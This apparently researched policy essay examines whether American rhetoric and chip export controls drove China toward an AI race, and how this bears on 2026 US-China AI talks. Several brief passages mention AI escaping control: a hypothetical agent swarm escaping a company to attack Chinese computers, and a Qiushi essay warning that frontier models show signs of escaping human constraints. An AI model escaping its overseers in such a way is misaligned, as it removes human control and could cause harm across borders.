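The record since 2016 shows that China was not racing for superintelligence, and there is little sign that it has started. This supports only half of the common claim that American rhetoric and chip controls pushed China into such a race. For industry and chips, the record fits well with another claim, that Beijing was set on leading the world in AI whatever Americans did. Both claims could be partly true, since a government can want the world's strongest AI industry without trying to build superintelligence.

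### The 2017 plan and what prompted it

*From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology companies were investing heavily in AI well before the government set targets. In May 2016 the government issued its *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, partly to support start-ups and find new sources of growth, according to the translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

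The State Council, China's cabinet, set far more ambitious goals in July 2017. It wanted China to be level with the world's best in AI by 2020, ahead in some technologies by 2025, and the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion. Foreign competition was one of its reasons. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council wrote that the major developed countries were using AI to become more competitive and protect their security, and that China should build a "first-mover advantage". It also wanted AI to drive growth, help with an ageing population and maintain "social stability". It admitted that China lagged in high-end chips.

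Observers linked the plan to two American developments. The first was a set of reports on the future of AI that the Obama administration published in late 2016. A New York Times article, *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, called the Chinese plan "remarkably similar" to them. The second was AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory, DeepMind, that beat the South Korean master Lee Se-dol at the board game Go in 2016 and the world's best player, China's Ke Jie, in May 2017. Quartz reported that two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the Times these defeats played a role in the plan. An article on the website of CNAS (2017), an American think tank, compared the defeats to the shock of Sputnik. The State Council released the plan only two months after Ke Jie lost, so his match can hardly have prompted the drafting, but Lee's defeat came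 early enough to have done so.

Neither development was a threat to China. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, after the plan came out. China's first big push therefore followed a demonstration of what AI could do and came before Americans had said much about beating China.

The plan's translators disagreed about its purpose. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers argued that the plan was mainly about China's own problems, such as the cost of health care and crowded cities, and that it would be a mistake to see it as a ploy for world domination. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw it as a science ministry's attempt to stay relevant. Elsa Kania thought that China's leaders regarded AI as a core part of international competition, including future warfare, and that China might overtake the United States. Many ministries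 had to approve the plan, so it could easily serve all these purposes.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that Chinese companies' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, above the American share. Some of the 2017 investment must have come before the plan came out in July. The state already had a large system of venture capital funds, the first of which dated from 2005, and the plan pointed them towards AI.

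### How Americans used the plan

Many American technologists saw the plan as a direct challenge, and the New York Times article likened it to the Apollo 11 Moon mission. Creemers had earlier contrasted the plan with a Moon landing, which he wrote is a single clear objective, whereas the plan read like a "Santa's list" with little explanation of how to achieve anything on it. Axios (2017) put the challenge more starkly, saying that China would catch up with American AI research by 2020 and lead the world a decade later.

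Americans then used the plan to argue for programmes of their own. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the United States faced a contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. In its 2025 advice to the White House, OpenAI still cited the deadline, warning of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri quotes this line as an example of how companies argue against regulation.

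China's AI plan is one of the clearest cases in AI of a declared aim alarming a rival. Americans were also reacting to surging Chinese investment, and the plan did cover military uses. But many of them mistook a sprawling document about economic development for a bid to dominate the world. Chinese officials could make the same mistake with American documents, though seeing such a bid in the 2025 AI Action Plan would take less misreading, because that plan states its aim openly.

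### A crackdown, then two shocks

Singer and Sheehan find that since 2017, China's leaders have tended to loosen control and encourage growth when they think the country is behind in technology, and to tighten control again when they feel strong.

China's leaders felt strong from 2020 to 2022. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and many in the party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI. The government stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. It also wrote strict rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

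American talk about competing with China was growing when Beijing punished its biggest technology companies, and the National Security Commission on AI published its warning in 2021. The timing suggests that such talk was not enough to make Beijing speed up. It might have had more effect on a government that thought it was behind.

Two shocks soon made it think so. The United States imposed its chip controls in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. ChatGPT showed that Chinese AI had fallen behind despite years of investment and confident official statements. The controls looked at the time like a threat to the whole industry's survival. They turned out to have only a modest effect at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

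The economy was also in its worst state for decades. Growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, property companies were failing, and people were protesting in the streets against pandemic lockdowns. By June 2023 youth unemployment had reached 21.3 percent.

The Chinese government responded by softening its draft rules for generative AI before issuing them in July 2023. Chinese scholars had held meetings and published objections to the draft, and Baidu, which had just opened its own chatbot to a limited group of users, had quietly lobbied for changes. Singer and Sheehan attribute the shift to technological competition and economic need.

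Talk of a decisive lead became prominent only in 2024, so it cannot have caused this change. Singer and Sheehan do not try to measure how much ChatGPT, the chip controls and the economy each contributed, but the kind of response is some evidence. Looser chatbot rules help companies that are behind in chatbots, and can create jobs if the industry grows, but they do not replace chips that China cannot buy. ChatGPT and the weak economy therefore explain the 2023 rules better than the controls do. The effect of the controls should show up mainly in chips.

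### Did the controls speed up China's chip drive?

Anthropic argues that China's drive to make its own chips began long before the export controls. It cites the industrial strategy Made in China 2025 and a national investment fund for chipmaking, both from the mid-2010s. Other evidence supports this. In 2017 the State Council listed chips among China's weaknesses, and Creemers wrote that Chinese officials saw dependence on foreign technology as a security risk. Alibaba and Baidu had both designed AI chips before the October 2022 controls.

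American policy could still have sped up China's chip programme, even though the programme came first. The Soviet Union already had a small atomic project before Hiroshima, and expanded it enormously afterwards.

In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping told its members to focus on mastering high-end chips and basic software, and to build AI systems that China could control by itself, according to the state media summary in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*, a podcast from a German research institute, describes this as a call for nationwide mobilisation. The newsletter Sinocism called the session "more bad news for Nvidia in China".

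The controls very probably strengthened this emphasis. Self-reliance was already party policy, but losing access to the best foreign chips makes it far more urgent. The summary does not prove the connection, because it never mentions the United States or export controls, and it also covers education, scientific research and the need to monitor AI for risks.

The choice of translation can also affect how the session is interpreted. In CSET's version, Xi wants China to "win superiority" in AI, while Sinocism translates the same passage as "gain the advantage". An American official may read the first as a bid for dominance, but the second could describe ordinary industrial policy.

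Anthropic gives a second reason not to worry that the controls have backfired. It sees little evidence that China's efforts will challenge American and allied leadership in advanced chips, and it cites Chinese AI executives who say a shortage of computing power is holding them back. This argument is about whether China's chip drive will succeed. The controls may still have led Beijing to speed up its chip programme, even if they slowed China's frontier AI by leaving its laboratories with fewer good chips than they would otherwise have had.

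One of those executives, from a large Chinese cloud company, called the impact of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's development of its own chips. If the executive is right, that development will now continue whether or not China can buy American chips. Tighter controls would not speed it up much, and David Sacks is wrong to hope that selling American chips would discourage it. But the executive runs a business that wants the chips, and is unlikely to say that buying them might harm a national priority.

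Anthropic also has an interest here, because the controls restrain its Chinese competitors. It replies that the people who call the controls futile are mainly Chinese officials and state media, who have their own reasons for saying so.

### AI+ and the other races

Xi also told the Politburo that China's AI should be "strongly oriented toward applications". In August 2025 the State Council turned this into a policy called AI+. SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+” Action Plan* lists its targets for adoption of the new generation of AI applications, such as agents and smart devices, as more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The State Council promises a "revolutionary leap in productive forces" in the policy's opening lines, which appear in Sinocism's *Opinion of the State Council* (2025).

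That is a huge ambition, but it is about using AI. The policy covers almost every industry, encourages several lines of research and supports open-source models, according to the summary in CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025). The state and patient private investors are to fund it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the policy. A later policy for manufacturing, also translated by CSET, aims to put three to five general-purpose models to work in factories, with a "secure and reliable supply" of the technology behind them.

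The State Council approved AI+ on 31 July 2025, just after the White House published its Action Plan. Officials could not have written it in that time, so it cannot be much of a response. The five-year plan that China published in March 2026 is a better test, because its drafters had more than seven months to react. It promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is too tentative for a crash programme. The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic than the English one. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. A serious state project to build AGI would need to pool the country's computing power, and the government has made no concerted move to do so.

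In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan writes that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to reach AGI, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He attributes this to government policy and to constraints on the industry. Limited access to chips is surely one of those constraints, since a company that cannot buy 100,000 of the best chips has good reason to make its models cheap to run and to sell them to factories. The export controls may therefore have changed what China pursues in AI more than how fast it advances.

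China is still competing in AI, and Washington could lose a great deal even if Beijing never tries to build superintelligence. In Anthropic's second scenario for 2028, China gains ground by using AI more widely, despite having weaker models. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese armed forces are buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

### What Chinese companies say they want

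The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba and Meta among the established companies now explicitly aiming for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues mostly doubt that China is racing, but they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were beginning to talk about superintelligence.

Their funding does not yet match what they say. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by May 2026, including from its stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some of China's best-known scientists also doubt that bigger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing,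 adds that relying entirely on scale would make little sense for companies with fewer advanced chips and less capital.

Chinese companies' statements that they want AGI are weak evidence that American policy provoked anyone. OpenAI makes similar statements for similar reasons, since the promise of AGI attracts researchers and investors. But the statements count against the claim that nobody in China is racing. If one of these companies made a breakthrough, the government could decide to back it within weeks.

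The Chinese state showed alarm in 2026, mainly about particular American models. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI's threats to China. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking was becoming automated, and warned that AI could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to the translation in *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026). Earlier in the year, a Chinese security analyst had said of Mythos that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

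Like the reactions to the AlphaGo defeats, these were responses to what a machine could do. Chen's job is to find threats, and neither he nor the analyst announced any new spending. Still, if Chinese officials fear capable American models more than American speeches, a larger lead will frighten them even if nobody boasts about it.

### *The Most Dangerous Fiction*

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the fullest case that China is not in the race Americans describe. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (May 2025, later a book chapter), he concludes that "US-associated actors" created and promoted almost all of the story of that race. He thinks AI could plausibly reach a point at which the leader has a decisive lead, one it can hold indefinitely and turn into lasting global power. But he calls it a fiction that China is racing the United States to that point.

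He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the evidence in The Wire China. Most of the influential policy advisers in China do not think AGI is imminent, and they think today's methods are promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have never made AGI a national target, and there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. A long resolution on reform that Xi and other leaders drafted in 2024 is about economic development and China's dependence on foreign technology.

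The evidence is good, but most of it concerns what the government has published or visibly done. A secret programme would not appear in a State Council document, although one large enough to matter would need data centres and power stations visible to satellites. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote the paper before Chinese officials had seen an AI that could find and exploit software flaws as well as Mythos does. But in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China was not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public.

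Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion about who tells the story does not answer Anthropic's claim that the Communist Party is "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power. The 2017 plan and Xi's 2025 remarks both support that claim. Anthropic and Ó hÉigeartaigh are largely talking about different goals.

The paper also creates a difficulty for critics of American policy. If China is still not racing for superintelligence, then four years of chip controls and two years of loud talk about winning have not provoked it into doing so. A critic can't use the same evidence to show both that China is relaxed about AGI and that American rhetoric has driven it into a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Rendall and colleagues say China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. These claims avoid the contradiction because they are predictions.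 They could well come true, but the record so far gives them little support.

### Words, chip controls and ChatGPT

The main changes in Chinese policy all had several possible causes.

| Change in China | American talk before it | American measures before it | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI plan, 2017 | Very little about an AI race | No controls on AI chips | AlphaGo, China's economic and social problems |
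| Crackdown on technology companies, 2020–22 | Growing talk of rivalry | Limits on sales to particular companies | Confidence in Chinese AI, strong growth |
| Milder AI rules, 2023 | Little yet about a decisive lead | Chip controls of October 2022 | ChatGPT, weak economy |
| Renewed push for Chinese chips, April 2025 | Aschenbrenner, Amodei, Trump's "dominance" order | Controls tightened in 2023 and 2024 | Long-standing policy of self-reliance |
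| AI+ and the five-year plan, 2025–26 | The Action Plan | Some controls loosened | DeepSeek's success, weak economy |

American talk explains the least about China's behavior. China made two of its biggest moves, in 2017 and 2023, before talk of a decisive lead became prominent, and the crackdown went in the opposite direction while hostility was rising. Commercial and scientific shocks explain more, since AlphaGo and ChatGPT each came shortly before a Chinese push to catch up. The export controls probably did the most to make domestic chips a higher priority for China.

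American rhetoric may have effects that the table would not show. The Chinese participant in Shanghai who complained about the Action Plan's first line was worried about losing an argument over safety, and a government can drop a safety rule without spending more on AI. If Singer and Sheehan are right that Chinese leaders loosen control when they feel behind, anything that convinces them they are losing could lead them to drop safety rules. A new American model would probably do more to convince them than American boasting, though boasting might too.

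The second Trump administration has combined louder talk with looser controls, which comes close to testing whether Beijing responds more to words or to controls. If it responds mainly to words, it should by now be moving towards a national AGI project, but the cautious phrase in the five-year plan suggests that it was not doing so by March 2026. Permission to buy H200 chips should have made China's chip drive somewhat less urgent if controls matter most. This second test is weaker, because a Chinese planner who remembers the 2022 export controls would expect the next president to cut off the supply again, and would keep building factories.

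Chinese records could separate these causes much better:

- **Briefings for the leadership.** Zheng Nanning, a professor from Xi'an, lectured the Politburo before Xi spoke in April 2025, but the state media summary does not report what he said. His text and similar papers would show whether leaders were hearing about American essays, American models or missing chips.
- **Dated drafts of AI+ and the five-year plan.** If the passages on AGI or self-reliance grew stronger after the Action Plan appeared, words would be a likelier cause.
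- **Monthly approvals by the chip fund, and orders for Chinese chips.** A jump just after October 2022 would point to the controls, while steady growth from before that date would support Anthropic.
- **Board papers from Alibaba and its competitors.** These would show when each company adopted AGI as a goal and whether it was thinking of Washington, OpenAI or its own share price.

The most useful document would be a letter in which a Chinese official asks for money and gives the reason, like the one Beria sent with the hydrogen bomb decrees. Until one appears, outsiders can watch for the government to start moving computing power from other users to one or two frontier laboratories. That would be expensive, unpopular with those who lost chips, and hard to explain as a policy for wider adoption.

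## Whether talk of winning has closed off cooperation

Even if China is not racing for superintelligence, it could still refuse to discuss AI safety with a country that says it wants to dominate. Critics of the race predict something like this. In a letter in The Straits Times on 24 September, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argued that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger".

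Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that the prospects for engaging China on AI safety are best when the United States has a large lead. Bessent said much the same that month about the talks then being planned.

Falcucci writes about what Americans say and Anthropic about how far ahead America is, so both could be right. If so, the best basis for talks would be a large lead that nobody boasted about. Both could also be wrong, if other issues, such as Taiwan or trade, determine whether the two governments talk.

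### September 2026

The American and Chinese governments were already quarrelling about AI, and preparing to discuss it, when Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May to start official AI talks. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that they would take place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington and would be the first under Trump. In early September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation.

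On 9 September, China's commerce ministry called the accusations further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" and a monopoly of computing power, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said some American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. In the same statement, it noted that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and said China was willing to have "constructive and professional discussions".

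Stan reported that the ministry's remark about hegemony was aimed at Amodei's essay. That is almost certainly a mistake, because the ministry made the remark three days before the essay came out. The harshest official language of the month was therefore a response to an accusation by American government agencies, backed by a threat of sanctions, and not to an executive's views on winning.

The foreign ministry gave the official reply to Amodei on 14 September, when its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, briefly condemned fearmongering and said that all parties should work together on AI.

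State media said much more. Global Times counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. Its report, which People's Daily Online republished, quoted Amodei's hope that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" and included Xiang Ligang's complaint that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, thought Amodei was protecting his company from cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said an AI company gains a higher valuation and more political weight when people see it as "strategic infrastructure". He added that the long-term risks should be taken seriously.

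Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question would be what cooperation would consist of if America wants help with the safety of frontier AI but restricts the chips that frontier AI needs. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for four decades and still signed several arms control treaties with it. But the main treaties of the 1970s limited two arsenals of roughly similar strength, whereas Amodei is asking China to accept limits while it is behind and to stay behind.

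The talks still went ahead, and by 21 September, nine days after the essay, Chinese and American teams had discussed AI alongside trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Xi was due in Washington on 24 September, the day Falcucci's letter appeared.

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" is a better test of the critics' prediction than Amodei's essay, because Trump runs the government that China was about to negotiate with. He made it on 13 September, 11 days before Xi was due to visit, and the visit went ahead.

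### What the presidents agreed

*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (The White House, 2026) describes the visit's results on AI in three sentences. The two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, planned another exchange by November, and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council published almost the same text a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

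The American and Chinese accounts differ mainly in what they call the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants to replace it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to the new term. The Chinese text, however, calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name could mislead, since the talks are about AI in general.

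The published wording on AI contains no limit on how fast either country may develop it, no shared safety tests and no change to export controls. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) described the visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". On safety, Xi was more cautious than Trump, although China was the country that had been called a grave danger. According to the same article, Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

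The incident channel is modest but could be useful. Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and began attacking computers in China, Chinese officials who had received no warning might mistake this for a deliberate American attack and retaliate.

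For the channel to prevent this, the company would have to tell Washington quickly, Washington would have to admit the failure to its main rival, and somebody in Beijing would have to answer and believe the warning. None of these steps is certain. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. By mid-November 2026, neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

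The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Those communications could matter as much as the AI channel if an AI incident looked like an attack.

### What has happened since

The Chinese government spoke well of the agreement at first, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported on 28 September. By 21 October its commerce ministry was protesting again, this time against American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

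On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying the new dialogue had been launched. But the November exchange was still to come on 17 November, and a public account of it is hard to find, so it is unclear whether it took place on time.

The year's protests make a poor guide to whether China would talk:

| Chinese protest in 2026 | Next step in the talks |
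|---|---|
| 24 April: the foreign ministry tells Washington to stop "technological coercion" | May: Trump and Xi agree to start AI talks |
| 9 September: the commerce ministry condemns American "hegemony" | By 21 September: the two teams discuss AI |
| 14 September: the foreign ministry condemns "fearmongering" | 25–26 September: both governments announce the incident channel |
| 21 October: the commerce ministry opposes sanctions | 11 November: Bessent says the dialogue has been launched |

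The April protest, in Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), was about alleged theft of intellectual property from American AI laboratories. In each of these cases, China made an angry statement but did not call off the talks. So the claim that hostile language makes Beijing refuse to talk is wrong, at least for 2026.

September was arguably an easy test, because the presidents had agreed to the talks four months earlier and cancelling a state visit over an executive's essay would have been absurd. The damage might instead appear in what the two sides were willing to agree to. Their agreement was thin, but the essay can't have caused that. Three days before the essay appeared, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, was already calling the summit a "maintenance check" on earlier commitments and expecting few major announcements. Years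 of talk about dominance could still have lowered everybody's expectations, but so could many other things.

The episode offers little support for Anthropic's prediction either. The company did not think America had a large lead in 2026, yet the talks took place. A larger lead might have helped the talks or hindered them.

Each side also believes the other is negotiating out of weakness. Bessent thinks China is talking because America is ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July. If both governments negotiate more readily when they think they are winning, a belief in rough parity may be enough to get them talking. A binding agreement is harder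 to reach, because each may expect better terms later.

### The record since 2023

China and the United States have cooperated on AI while Washington was tightening its chip controls. In October 2023 the Biden administration closed gaps in the previous year's rules. That month Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for countries to work together on AI risks and opposed exclusive groups and "technological monopolies".

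Two weeks later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, both countries signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Biden and Xi then met near San Francisco and agreed to hold official talks on AI.

These talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and no second round followed while Biden was president. China also attended the next international AI summit, in Seoul that month, but did not sign the ministers' statement. But at the United Nations that year, each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI, the American one on safe and trustworthy AI and the Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop it.

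The best-known result came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short, and nobody could verify compliance. The United States had already adopted this policy for its own weapons in 2022, so it gave up nothing by agreeing. But the statement followed months of talks between the two countries and explicitly limited a military use of AI. It came two years into the chip controls and a few weeks after Amodei proposed the entente strategy.

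The next official talks on AI were in September 2026, more than two years after Geneva. That gap is better evidence for the critics, because it covers the years when Americans spoke most loudly about winning. But Washington was at least as reluctant as Beijing, which weakens that evidence. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and the United States refused to. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that America rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

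The same attitude that produced the talk of dominance may have made the administration uninterested in cooperation. If so, dropping the rhetoric would not have made the talks happen sooner.

China has meanwhile been building its own institutions. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026. Xi gave a speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 on building a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance, according to the transcript of a 17 July press conference by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

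These proposals also serve China's interests. A rule against unilateral restrictions on technology would end the export controls, and a forum with many developing countries would suit Beijing better than one that Washington organises. American diplomats have good reason to bargain over such proposals, but it is hard to argue that China has withdrawn from the subject.

### The *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people don't intend and might even threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie Endowment researcher who studies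 Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The warning closely resembles Amodei's. Two months earlier, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had also called for China to speed up the creation of a system for managing AI's security risks. Several years of American talk about winning have evidently not stopped people close to the leadership from taking the danger seriously. That may be easier now that they can cite the behaviour of actual models.

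The essay also blames weak cooperation on "individual countries", without naming the United States. It says they have repeatedly imposed unilateral export controls, treated too many AI questions as matters of national security, and formed club-like groups outside the United Nations that impose a single set of values. It says this has steadily reduced trust between the major powers and held up work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint assessment of risks.

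Most of these complaints are about policy measures. The complaint about clubs is different, because "an exclusive group that promotes one set of values" describes the entente strategy fairly, if in hostile terms. A coalition of democracies would therefore cause some offence even if its members never spoke of military superiority. The essay doesn't quote any American talking about winning, although the complaint about national security comes close. If its author is right about the causes, looser controls or a seat in the coalition's discussions would help more than milder speeches.

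There are reasons to be careful with this explanation. A party journal has an obvious motive to blame export controls, which China wants removed. The essay also lists causes that have nothing to do with Washington:

- International negotiations take years, while AI changes within months.
- Too many organisations work on AI governance without coordinating.
- Countries that accept the same broad principles cannot agree on how to audit algorithms or classify risks.

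The essay proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, to build trust for harder ones later. This is a sensible way for distrustful governments to begin, but it is very slow compared with the 6 to 12 months within which Amodei fears a swarm could take over the internet. It would also postpone cooperation on loss of control over AI, the danger the essay describes most dramatically.

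Eleven days later the journal's website, 求是网, published a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). It is mostly the essay's opening, so it keeps the warning about human survival but not the criticism of export controls.

### Hostile descriptions and public opinion

Falcucci's letter is mainly about Western countries. He thinks presenting China as an ideological, military and technological threat makes it harder for democracies to cooperate with the country, even if the description is accurate.

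He says a study found that negative descriptions of an adversary increase public resistance to cooperating against common threats. He does not name the study or say how many people took part, what they read or how much their answers changed, so readers cannot judge how strong the effect is. He acknowledges that the study covered the public, not the political leaders who make decisions.

How much such an effect would matter depends on the agreement. Trump and Xi set up a hotline without asking voters or legislators. But two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve an American treaty on the pace of AI, and senators who had spent years calling China a supervillain would find it awkward to vote for such a treaty. Public hostility could therefore make a large agreement impossible without affecting small ones. That would be consistent with what has happened so far, but it is only a guess, because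 neither government has yet proposed a large agreement.

Falcucci allows that the case for export controls may be sound, but criticises Amodei for giving them so much prominence in an appeal for partnership. He wants leaders to talk more about what both countries stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in the strategic arms talks of the 1970s. Jervis gave similar advice about the stag hunt. Washington would give up very little by following this advice, since it could keep all its controls and describe them less aggressively.

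### Other reasons for weak cooperation

Verification may be the biggest obstacle. The two countries' AI agreements so far haven't needed inspections. Nobody checks whether a human controls China's nuclear weapons, and a hotline doesn't require either side to trust what the other is doing in its data centres. A limit on the pace of AI would require that trust, and even friendly governments might hesitate to sign one if they couldn't check compliance.

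Hostile talk can make this problem worse, because a country that believes its rival wants to dominate it will suspect that inspectors are spies. But a change of tone would not produce the missing inspection methods.

Disputes over Taiwan have a much clearer record of closing off talks than speeches about winning in AI. China cut several military channels in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It has not ended an AI dialogue because of a speech about winning. At the May 2026 summit, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, and the White House left the subject out of its account of the meeting, Fox News reported. A crisis over Taiwan would probably end the AI talks regardless of what anyone had said about AI.

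AI has also become part of the trade negotiations. Diplomats and technology officials led the Geneva talks in 2024, but trade teams now coordinate AI issues, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis attributes this to the trade teams already meeting often and having a fairly stable relationship. They are likely to spend more time on matters such as export controls, according to the same analysis.

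If the same officials handle chips and safety, they can trade one for the other, as Goldstein and Salib recommend. But officials who work mainly on tariffs may know little about how a model escapes control, and a dispute over soybeans or rare earths could also interrupt the safety talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted after the May summit were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

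Domestic politics limits both governments. Before the September summit, Heritage advised against strategic concessions, and politicians in both American parties have attacked chip sales to China. A president who loosened export controls in return for a slowdown would be accused of giving away the lead. Chinese leaders have told their country for years that it must not depend on foreign technology, so they could hardly sign a deal that openly kept China second. Their internal debates are secret, so it is hard to know how much room they have to compromise.

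Trump's lack of interest in slowing down may be the most immediate obstacle to a pacing agreement. Even if Beijing wanted to negotiate one, it would first have to persuade Washington.

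## Whether a lead could be kept, turned into power and spent on safety

Provoking a race is worth the danger only if the lead lasts, gives the leader real power over its rivals, and gives it time that it uses to make AI safer. By late 2026 the United States had a huge advantage in chips, but its models were only months ahead.

### How far ahead American models are

Estimates of the lead published in late 2026 range from about three months to nine. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match scores closed models had already reached. On 3 December it put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, 93 days behind. A week earlier, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put Chinese models up to nine months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that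 combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Its average for the best open-weight models since January 2026 is four months.

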